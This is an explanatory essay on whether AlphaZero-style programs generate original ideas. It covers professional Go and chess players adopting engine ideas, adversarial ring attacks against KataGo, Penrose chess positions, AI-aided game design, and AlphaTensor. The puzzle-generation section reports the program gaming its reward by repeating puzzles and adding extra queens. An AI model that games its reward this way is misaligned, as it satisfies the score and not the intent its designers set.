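The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a different move of equal strength would have scored nothing. Players could also have raised their scores by getting better at guessing AlphaZero's style, without necessarily playing better chess. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so other researchers could use a current engine to check how much better AlphaZero's moves were.

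The low first scores are the best evidence that AlphaZero had something to teach. World-class players found its move in only a quarter of the puzzles, although the researchers had deliberately selected difficult ones. This shows that the ideas were unfamiliar to these four players in these positions, but not that no human had ever had them. The method also favours ideas just beyond what grandmasters already know, because a much more distant idea would be hard to learn from four examples, and the study could not have distinguished it from a useless one.

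Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they had no reliable way to put the concepts into words. Dharna and colleagues point out that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English. This may make such lessons easier, but according to *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, earlier work on Go language models found that a good move can come with an inaccurate explanation and misused terms.

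## Whether human players took up the machine's ideas

Researchers chose which of AlphaZero's concepts the four grandmasters studied. Other professionals decided for themselves what to learn from the new programs, and their game records show which ideas they kept using.

If experts adopt a machine's idea and play better because of it, the idea was valuable and they weren't already using it. They may still have known about it, as Go players knew about the early 3-3 invasion. Halina reports that before AlphaGo, Go professionals generally agreed that humans were approaching perfect play, so a large improvement afterwards would be evidence that they had learned from the machine.

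A move's popularity alone is weaker evidence. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised an opening move, and professionals soon stopped playing it, although it had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives this as an example of players deferring to a prestigious source. Players could defer in the same way to a program that beats every champion. Win rates don't settle the matter either, because one player still loses when both have improved.

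### Better moves in Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo as an outside judge. They collected 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo chose its own move in each position, and the researchers scored the human move as

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

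with win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97.

The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose. Choi, Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison, before and after the first public release of a strong AI Go program, in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the quality of play was fairly stable until that release in early 2017, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

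Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the data and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first departs on the tenth move scores 50. This score tends to fall over time because the growing record covers more sequences. After 2016–17 it rose sharply, which means that professionals were departing from known sequences earlier.

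The next table combines the two measures. It shows the average quality of a move, in percentage points, relative to a familiar move from before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as the others, but they started from a lower level, and even after AlphaGo they were about 0.1 points worse than familiar moves on average. Each game has only one novel move among the 60 in the data, so novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the average improvement. Playing a novel move early may have led to better moves later in the game, which this comparison would not measure. The study's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, but Shin and colleagues list that as a question for future research.

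### Copying or understanding

Professionals might have achieved all this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have left every earlier game in the record, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
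- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These replies improved as well.
- They added 600,000 moves from AI games to the record, as if the programs had played them just before AlphaGo's win. Sequences that people had copied from a program should then have stopped counting as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

These tests make it very unlikely that professionals were only reciting whole openings, but they are worse at detecting smaller-scale copying. A player can memorise a corner sequence, such as AlphaGo's shortened 3-3 invasion, and use it while the rest of the board is new. A move that differs from KataGo's may also match another program's. But a player who knows when a memorised sequence fits the rest of the board has understood something about it.

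The best evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement comes from South Korean Go players who were doing military service when the new software came out and couldn't use it. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shin and other researchers, which found that these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers presumably also had less time to practise, so the comparison isn't perfect.

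Even if access to the programs clearly improved human play, that would not show that the programs had new ideas. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) found that Western European chess players improved after chess computers went on sale there in 1977, and that players in the former Soviet Union began to catch up when the machines reached them after 1989. According to Bilalić and colleagues, these early computers were too weak to help elite players much. They helped other players by giving them an opponent to practice against at any time, and some of the improvement in Go may have come from the same kind of practice.

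### A trend older than AlphaGo

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of human Go games, in which players' moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, even before such programs existed. The rate of matching moves then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The steep rise fits the idea that people copied the machine, but the slower rise before it must have had other causes.

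Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a similar pattern in the complexity of professional games. They measured "tension", which is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another. In each of many trials, they placed an extra stone on a random empty point, used KataGo to re-estimate who would own each part of the board, and recorded which parts shifted together. This gave them a network of links between groups and contested areas, and they measured its overall strength by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix.

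In professional games, tension was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, climbed from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the climb began around the time of the first Monte Carlo programs, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs played no better than strong amateurs, so professionals probably learned little from them. AlphaGo more plausibly sped up a change that people had started.

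Professionals also did not adopt every feature of the machines' play. AlphaGo jumped to distant parts of the board much more often than people did. Professionals since 2016, however, have played slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors, and more often in contact with their opponent's stones. The higher tension in their games therefore probably doesn't come from imitating where the programs put their stones.

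### Carlsen and AlphaZero

In chess, Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treated AlphaZero's arrival as a sudden outside event and studied whether the world's best players adopted its ideas. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they describe the result as the first causal evidence that unsupervised AI affects how people produce ideas. They report a firm finding of adoption only for Magnus Carlsen, who has the highest classical rating in history, and write that other players "may have done the same".

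In June 2019 Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said he had "become a very different player in terms of style". Bilalić and colleagues say he clearly favoured activity over material from 2018 onwards, often sacrificing for long-term advantages. He also had a practical reason to pay attention to AlphaZero. In DeepMind's test from human openings, it won 27 of its 50 games as White in the main line of the Spanish (Ruy Lopez). New In Chess notes that this was Carlsen's main opening at the time, and that no human opponent had come close to troubling him in it.

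Between July 2018 and October 2020 Carlsen played 125 games against top-level opponents without a loss, winning 42. The timing fits AlphaZero's influence only loosely, because DeepMind had published just ten games when the run began and released most of the others five months later. But Leela was already available by then, and Doknjas writes in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess* that top grandmasters got ideas from the whole wave of neural engines that AlphaZero inspired. Carlsen's own account is good evidence that AlphaZero influenced him. His moves alone aren't enough to tell whether a particular rook's-pawn advance came from DeepMind's games, from Leela, or from another grandmaster who had studied either.

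It is also unclear how much the new ideas helped. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of a recent version of Stockfish. The moves came from the games of the world's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65. The best players improved gradually from the mid-1990s, with no jump after AlphaZero, and their accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021. The researchers suggest that shorter time limits or playing from home during the pandemic might explain the drop. Carlsen's play in 2018 and 2019 was among his most accurate, but slightly less accurate than in 2012–2013.

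The study doesn't rule out that Carlsen adopted AlphaZero's ideas. It left out the first ten moves of every game, where players are most likely to use ideas they prepared with an engine, and it would detect a change of style only if the moves became more accurate. A new plan can help a player without making the moves more accurate, because opponents may handle it badly.

The economist Tyler Cowen, discussing the paper on Marginal Revolution, grants that AlphaZero produced new ideas, such as frequently advancing the rook's pawn and occasionally moving the queen to a corner on its own side of the board. But he thinks these ideas account for a very small part of the overall improvement in chess, and that the internet contributed far more by helping to find more good players. He gives no measurements to support this.

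Bilalić and colleagues give a good reason for the much larger effect in Go. Chess engines were already about 200 Elo points above the best humans before neural networks arrived, and the networks added less than 30 more. In Go, Crazy Stone was rated about 2,000 when the best humans were close to 4,000, and the new programs passed 5,000. Go professionals got their first superhuman programs and their first self-play programs at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the Go data how much they gained from learning from a much stronger player and how much from ideas that only self-play would have found.

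### More variety or less

When professionals leave known sequences of moves earlier, their games as a group don't necessarily become more varied, because many players may adopt the same new move and make it standard within a year.

Beheim measured the variety of opening moves in 118,348 Go games between humans from 1600 to 2024, using the kind of entropy measure that McGrath and colleagues applied to chess. Variety in the first two moves was at its lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change has since returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas in the early 20th century Japanese players abandoned openings that had been standard for generations and tried many new ones.

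Beheim's results are compatible with the increase in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because the two studies covered different parts of the game. The first two moves usually show only which corner points the players prefer. An early 3-3 invasion comes later, so players could change their minds about it completely without affecting Beheim's main measure. Beheim also compared games over their first 50 moves and found no new clusters, but the first three moves largely determine which cluster a game belongs to.

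The same data contain some evidence that play has become less varied. One of the most popular openings, in which both players start on the fourth-line points of neighbouring corners, branched into many more continuations during the internet era and into fewer after 2016. But the overall decline in variety began in the 1980s, alongside a shift from many small communities of players to a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, therefore warns against blaming AI for convergence without separating the program's effect from that of the channels through which it reached people.

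In *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 chess players for more than five years on Lichess, a free website where players can have an engine assess every move of a finished game. Players who used this feature more also improved more, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation. Using 42 major updates to the site as natural experiments, they also found that the feedback caused the player population as a whole to converge on common strategies and narrow its repertoire.

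This is the strongest evidence that engines make play more uniform, though it comes from ordinary online players, not professionals. It also has little to do with originality, because players who all consult the same engine will tend to play more alike whether its advice is new or old.

In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that intensive reliance on AI had similarly flattened differences in style among strong players. All the experts said that surprise and variability remain crucial in games between people, which gives players a reason to keep looking for moves their opponents have not prepared for.

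## Unfamiliar positions, changed rules and new games

Professionals learned from the programs by studying games under standard rules, the same conditions the programs trained in. Other researchers have departed from those conditions by steering programs into positions that self-play rarely reaches, changing the board or the rules, and using programs to design games. These experiments help to show whether an AlphaZero-style system learns a whole game or only the part it usually plays.

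### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Judging which groups will survive is a basic skill in the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They used AlphaZero's method with two main changes. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to supply the moves on KataGo's turns, so it could find moves that exploited KataGo's particular mistakes. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the program's own network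 for both sides.

The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. The attacker's own network started out random, and it first played against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a stronger version, or one that searched more.

The first successful attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go, under which a few stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's area. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were over, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games this way, though its training used only about 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost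 all 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the repaired version found a much more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large group in a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

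This attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attack's win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched longer, to 82% over 50 games at a million simulations per move and 72% over 50 games at ten million, a search that would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player that most amateurs can beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. An Elo scale can't represent this rock-paper-scissors relationship, because it gives each player a single number.

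People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the study, learned it from the game records and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against the separately trained Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

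In ordinary play, the best humans are still well behind. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading player, played a three-game match against KataGo and received a two-stone advantage, which Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, and Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 '인간승리'…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory. Pelrine had given KataGo nine stones, though the versions and settings of KataGo differed, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

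The ring attack is also a candidate for machine originality. KataGo's developer had already seen several Go networks misjudge ring-shaped groups, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness in the three years that players and professionals had been using KataGo. A program found a way to force such a position from an empty board, and people then learned the strategy from it. The researchers chose the goal of beating this one opponent but did not suggest the ring.

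### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

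Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives the results of ring attacks. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same work.

| Network under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
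| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network of a different type (a transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers trained a new or improved attacker for almost every row, so the figures show what each attacker achieved and do not rank the defences exactly. An attacker with more training might have done better.

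The second defence made attacks harder but did not make the network safe. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final network reliably beat all the earlier attackers but lost to the last one in 42% of games. An attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of its games when the network ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096.

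The third defence tested a possible explanation for the vulnerability. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods, learn a local method of judging whether a group will survive that fails on larger groups. A transformer can combine information from distant points in a single layer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games. It won two of three games against professionals but was even more vulnerable than the other defended networks in the table. It also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo.

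*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers to make a stronger Go player, raising its win rate against KataGo models from 53.6% to 60.9%. Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid judged ring positions better than a plain convolutional network, but was still vulnerable.

With convolution ruled out as the main cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with the same habits may never have to correct a misjudgement they share. This is plausible, and it fits the way a wrong value estimate can keep a program from finding a good move, but they inferred it by ruling out another explanation. Nobody has trained an equally strong Go program without self-play to see whether it avoids the error, and the cause could be something common to all deep networks. The newest KataGo network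 in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't cover later ones.

Tseng and colleagues also found one attack that did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions made the recapture illegal. The attacker then rescued a group that had been dead. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the network made the mistake despite having the relevant information. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations per move and worked less well against longer searches.

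A person who has seen one ring attack can usually recognise the others, because the differences between them hardly affect how to defend. The networks learned to stop one version and then lost to another with a larger ring or a smaller group inside it, which suggests they had not learned the general idea. KataGo can find strong moves that professionals had missed, but it can also misjudge something a novice can learn in a few minutes.

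### Penrose positions and a team of players

Some chess positions are also much harder for engines than for people. The best known come from Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist who argues that human understanding involves more than computation. In one, Black has far more pieces than White, but a wall of pawns shuts in Black's queen and rooks, and all of Black's bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Most players see this quickly, while an engine that counts material scores the position as winning for Black.

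Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave such positions to AlphaZero in *Diversifying AI*. One set contained 53 Penrose positions and fortresses, which are defensive setups that the stronger side cannot break. A smaller "challenge set" contained puzzles whose solutions take several moves. This version of AlphaZero had a shorter training run than usual, but it ran a million simulations per position.

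| How AlphaZero trained | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play that could start from the puzzle positions | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| The same, plus positions from midway through the solutions | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| The same, plus more random choice of moves | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| The same, plus changes to the counter for the fifty-move draw rule | 94.1% | 100% |

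In the original Penrose position, the network gave every legal move about the same probability. It first estimated that White would win, but after the search it estimated that White would lose. Once AlphaZero had played training games that started from the puzzles, both its first estimate and its search gave the correct result, a draw.

The researchers gave AlphaZero only the starting positions, so it found the solutions by playing. But choosing which positions to practise was still a large hint, and they then tested it on the same positions. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on a random part of the Penrose set and tested it on the rest, which were similar puzzles, it solved 88.2%. When they trained it on one of Penrose's own positions and tested it on another, rather different one, it solved only 11.8%.

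They conclude that nothing in these puzzles is beyond computation. The results support this for the positions they tested, since AlphaZero eventually solved nearly all of them. Ordinary self-play failed because it almost never reaches such positions and because random variation seldom finds the long sequences that solve them.

Zahavy and colleagues then tried to get some of the same benefit without showing AlphaZero the puzzles. They trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that tells the network which player's turn it is to act. One player was rewarded only for winning. The other nine also received a reward for placing their pieces differently from their nearest teammate, which depends on

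1 − (d / L)³

where d is the distance between the two players' average piece placements and L is a target distance that the researchers chose. If d is half of L, the factor is 0.875 and the reward pushes the players apart. At d = L it is zero, and the players concentrate on winning. If d is one and a half times L, the factor is −2.375, which pulls the players back together. Without this limit, a player could earn rewards by playing strangely and badly.

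The team played no more training games in total than a single AlphaZero. Its members preferred different openings and pawn structures, and some castled earlier than others. For each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a simple rule based on the search results picked one player's answer.

After the full training run and with 100 million simulations per position, the team's solve rate was 9.2 percentage points higher than its best single player's on a set of 200 puzzles that computer chess fans had collected. On four other sets, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.7. A perfect rule for picking the right player would have added another 2.5 to 15.8 points, so the team often found a solution that the rule in use failed to choose. The team also solved two of the hardest Penrose positions, but practice on the puzzles themselves had produced a much larger improvement.

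The team also played a single AlphaZero from 74 openings that Matthew Sadler had chosen because they favour one side, with 400 simulations per move. The team's strongest player scored 54.3%, a lead of about 30 Elo points. Choosing the player with the best record in each opening raised the score to 57.2%, a lead of about 50.

The AI players' varied moves were not necessarily new. Zahavy and colleagues looked at eight popular openings where human players tend to choose different moves, and found that grandmasters had already played every move the team of AI players chose. The researchers had also decided that the players should differ and defined what counted as different. Within that definition the players developed their own preferences, much as McGrath and colleagues had found that separate training runs of AlphaZero differed in their preference for the Berlin defence.

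### What carries over to another game

Engineers can retrain AlphaZero's algorithm for a new game, but a network that has learned one game generally can't play another. The chess network can't play shogi at all, because its input and output formats can't represent a 9 × 9 board or the dropping of a captured piece.

After a small rule change, AlphaZero's network may still work but misjudge some positions. Suppose stalemate in chess, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check, counted as a loss for that player instead of a draw. The existing network could still accept every position, and the search could apply the new rule whenever it reached a stalemate. But many endings with a king and pawn against a lone king are drawn only because of stalemate. The network would still evaluate these as draws, so AlphaZero might avoid an ending that it could now win. Further self-play under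 the new rule should correct these evaluations.

A network's design determines which board sizes it can play on. Convolutional layers can work on a board of any size, but AlphaZero's last layers had fixed connections to each point. KataGo summarises the whole board in a way that doesn't depend on its size, so one network can play on several sizes. Even so, the release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 recommend separate networks for 9 × 9 boards and for boards larger than 19 × 19. The main network's skill carries over to some extent, but specialised training is still worthwhile.

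*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* shows the algorithm's flexibility. It applied the same mixed design to Go on 9 × 9 and 19 × 19 boards and to Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The design raised playing strength in all three.

Dennis Soemers and colleagues tried to transfer trained networks directly between games in Ludii, a system that describes more than a thousand board games in a common language. Because the descriptions use shared terms, they could match an input such as "a piece of this player stands here" in one game with the same input in another, and copy the corresponding weights. Some of the copied networks played the new game well without further training. Transfer was more reliable between versions of one game, such as smaller and larger boards, than between games with different aims.

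This is true transfer, because the network uses what it learned in one game to play another. But people supplied the shared language that made the transfer possible, and the program did not notice the resemblance between the games on its own. These limits matter for the argument about originality because Halina treats the lack of domain-general understanding as the main difference between AlphaGo's problem solving and animal insight.

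### Testing new rules for chess

Designing a good game is a different task from playing one, and Demis Hassabis has suggested testing whether machines can invent a game as good as Go. Programs have already helped with parts of game design, while people set the aims.

In 2020 Nenad Tomašev, Vladimir Kramnik and colleagues used AlphaZero to examine nine changes to the rules of chess. One removed castling, another made stalemate a win, and others let pawns move sideways or let players capture their own pieces. Top-level chess has many draws, and players often follow memorised openings for much of the game. The researchers wanted rules that would reduce both problems while keeping the game recognisable.

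Learning how a new rule affects strong play normally requires waiting until people become strong at the new game. The researchers instead trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each set of rules and let it play against itself. They compared White's win rate, the draw rate and the value of each piece, and Kramnik studied the games for new patterns. Some variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess, and the relative values of the pieces differed between variants.

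Kramnik strongly advocated chess without castling, which leaves the kings exposed for longer, and in 2021 he played a match under that rule against Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion. People proposed all nine changes and decided what would make a game attractive, while AlphaZero showed how each game might look when played very well. A game that is balanced when AlphaZero plays it may not be balanced for people, who make more mistakes and defend difficult positions less accurately.

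### Programs that write the rules

Cameron Browne's program Ludi, which he developed for his doctorate in the late 2000s, produced new rules itself. It started from existing board games written in a formal language and combined and altered their rules. Computer players then played each new game, and Ludi scored it on measures such as how long it lasted, how often it ended in a draw and how uncertain the result remained. Browne chose the measures and weighted them using people's rankings of games.

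Ludi's best-known game is Yavalath, which a publisher later sold as a board game. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row without a fourth. This one-sentence rule lets a player threaten to make four and force the opponent to block, sometimes with a move that makes a losing three.

Yavalath has a good claim to originality by the standards used for moves. Its combination of rules was new, people enjoyed it enough to buy it, and no one had given Ludi the finished game. Its parts came from existing games, so it is an example of what Boden calls combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Ludi's players relied on ordinary search, not self-play learning. Ludi also produced many games that were not worth playing, so Browne and the human testers had an important part in recognising the good one.

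Graham Todd and colleagues replaced the random changes with a language model in 2024. They trained a code-writing model on games in Ludii's language to rewrite sections of a game's rules. An evolutionary program kept the most promising games while keeping them different from one another. Automated players checked whether each game was balanced, came to an end and gave players meaningful choices. The researchers again chose these criteria for a good game. The language model makes sensible rules more likely because it has learned what rules usually look like, but it learned this from human designs.

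### Generating chess puzzles

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a program to make chess puzzles that players would find creative. It first learned from a large collection of puzzles taken from games on Lichess, and then improved by trial and error. A generated position earned

- 1 point if it had a single solution and that solution was counter-intuitive,
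- 0 points if it was legal but failed either test,
- −2 points if it was illegal.

The solution counted as unique if the best move gave much better winning chances than the second-best. To measure whether it was counter-intuitive, the researchers compared shallow and deep searches by Stockfish and AlphaZero. A move scored highly if it looked bad at first and turned out to be winning only after a long search. The most important factor was how deep Stockfish had to search before it found the solution. Feng and colleagues adjusted the scoring formula using positions they had collected as good examples.

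The program found ways to earn points without making good puzzles. It generated the same successful puzzle repeatedly and added extra pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. The researchers therefore gave no points for positions with more of any piece than a normal game starts with. They also penalised the program for moving too far from the style of the Lichess puzzles, and rejected positions too similar to recent ones.

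The share of the program's positions that passed the test for counter-intuitive puzzles rose from 0.22% before this training to 2.5% afterwards, slightly more than the 2.1% of puzzles in the Lichess collection. In one example, White moves a rook and leaves both rooks undefended. Black takes one, and White replies with a quiet queen move to the corner that gives up the other. White's queen and bishop then have an attack that Black can't stop.

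Human experts rated the generated puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than composed puzzles from books, and almost as good as classic compositions. Three well-known experts also reviewed a booklet of selected puzzles and praised their creativity. This is good evidence that people valued the best puzzles, but the ratings apply only to selected puzzles. The researchers had filtered the output for attractive themes and picked the examples for the booklet, and most of the positions the program generated failed its own test.

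The program learned nothing from composed puzzles, so it could not have copied the classics directly. Its similarity filter compared new positions with the program's other output and a store that initially held Lichess puzzles, so a human composer may already have used the same idea.

The researchers turned criteria from books on chess creativity into a score. The program found positions that scored well, including some that experts admired. It also found easier ways to raise the score, by repeating itself or adding queens, and the researchers had to decide that this was not what they meant by creativity.

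## Self-play applied to mathematics and computing

Feng and colleagues had to invent a formula for what makes a chess puzzle good, and their program found ways to exploit it. Some research problems have a score that is much harder to exploit. For example, anyone can check whether a method for multiplying two grids of numbers is correct and count its steps. To use AlphaZero's method on such a problem, researchers turn it into a game with a starting position, legal moves, an end and a score. These games usually have only one player, but the program still chooses its moves by search and learns from its own games.

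### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries of the result C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The table gives the version of his method in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025). In the worked example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

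| | Multiplication | Where the result goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | add to c₁₂ and c₂₂ | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| 2 | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂ | subtract from c₁₁, add to c₁₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 3 | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) × b₁₁ | add to c₂₁, subtract from c₂₂ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| 4 | (a₁₂ − a₂₂) × (b₂₁ + b₂₂) | add to c₁₁ | (−2) × 15 = −30 |
| 5 | (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂) | add to c₁₁ and c₂₂ | 5 × 13 = 65 |
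| 6 | a₂₂ × (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | add to c₁₁ and c₂₁ | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 7 | (a₂₁ − a₁₁) × (b₁₁ + b₁₂) | add to c₂₂ | 2 × 11 = 22 |

The first entry of the result is −24 − 30 + 65 + 8 = 19, the same as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

Strassen's method saves more as matrices get larger, because a large matrix can be cut into four blocks and the method applied repeatedly to the blocks. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices need about 1.07 billion multiplications by the usual method and 282 million by Strassen's. MIT computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that people find it hard to think about large matrices directly, so they look for fast methods for small ones and reuse them. If a method multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications, the work for N × N matrices grows roughly as N to the power logₙ R, which is 3 for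 the usual method and about 2.81 for Strassen's.

### AlphaTensor's game

AlphaTensor is a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game played on a three-dimensional board. For multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, to get C, the board is a 4 × 4 × 4 block of numbers, called a tensor, with the entries of A along one side, those of B along another and those of C along the third. At the start, a cell holds 1 if the product of its A and B entries is one of the terms added to give its C entry. Eight cells hold 1, and the other 56 hold 0.

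On each move the player chooses three lists of four numbers, u, v and w. The lists u and v specify how to combine the entries of A and B respectively, and w specifies where to add the product of the two combinations. The program then subtracts uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ from every cell (i, j, k). The game ends when every cell is 0. The moves of a finished game, called a decomposition of the tensor, give a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

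Strassen's first multiplication corresponds to the lists (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). It clears one of the eight 1s but fills three empty cells. Over all seven moves, in the order of the table, the number of non-zero cells goes from 8 to 10, 10, 12, 12, 8, 4 and 0. The usual method clears one cell per move and takes eight moves. Whichever of Strassen's moves comes first, the number of non-zero cells rises before it falls, so it is a poor guide to progress, as the piece count was in some of AlphaZero's sacrifices.

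The player loses one point for each move. If the player runs out of moves, the program subtracts a further penalty based on how many more moves the remaining board might need. The network's value therefore estimates how many moves are left.

In the most interesting versions of the game, the player has more than a trillion possible moves, so AlphaTensor's network suggests a sample of them for the search to consider. Fawzi and colleagues made several other changes:

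- They generated five million practice boards by choosing moves at random and adding them up, which gave them a board and a known solution. Training on these boards together with the program's own games worked much better than either alone.
- They rewrote each problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms. A solution to any one of them converts back into a solution to the original.
- They used an optimistic value instead of an average one. No opponent can punish a risky line, and only the best game matters.
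- They trained one network on every size up to 5 × 5. It did better than networks trained on a single size, so some of what it learned on one problem transferred to others.

DeepMind (2022) describes AlphaTensor as "starting without any knowledge about existing matrix multiplication algorithms". This is true of the algorithms themselves, but the game AlphaTensor plays depends on mathematicians' much earlier discovery that decomposing the matrix multiplication tensor gives a method for multiplying matrices.

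### What AlphaTensor found, and how long its records lasted

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47, which Fawzi and colleagues believe is the first improvement in 50 years. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

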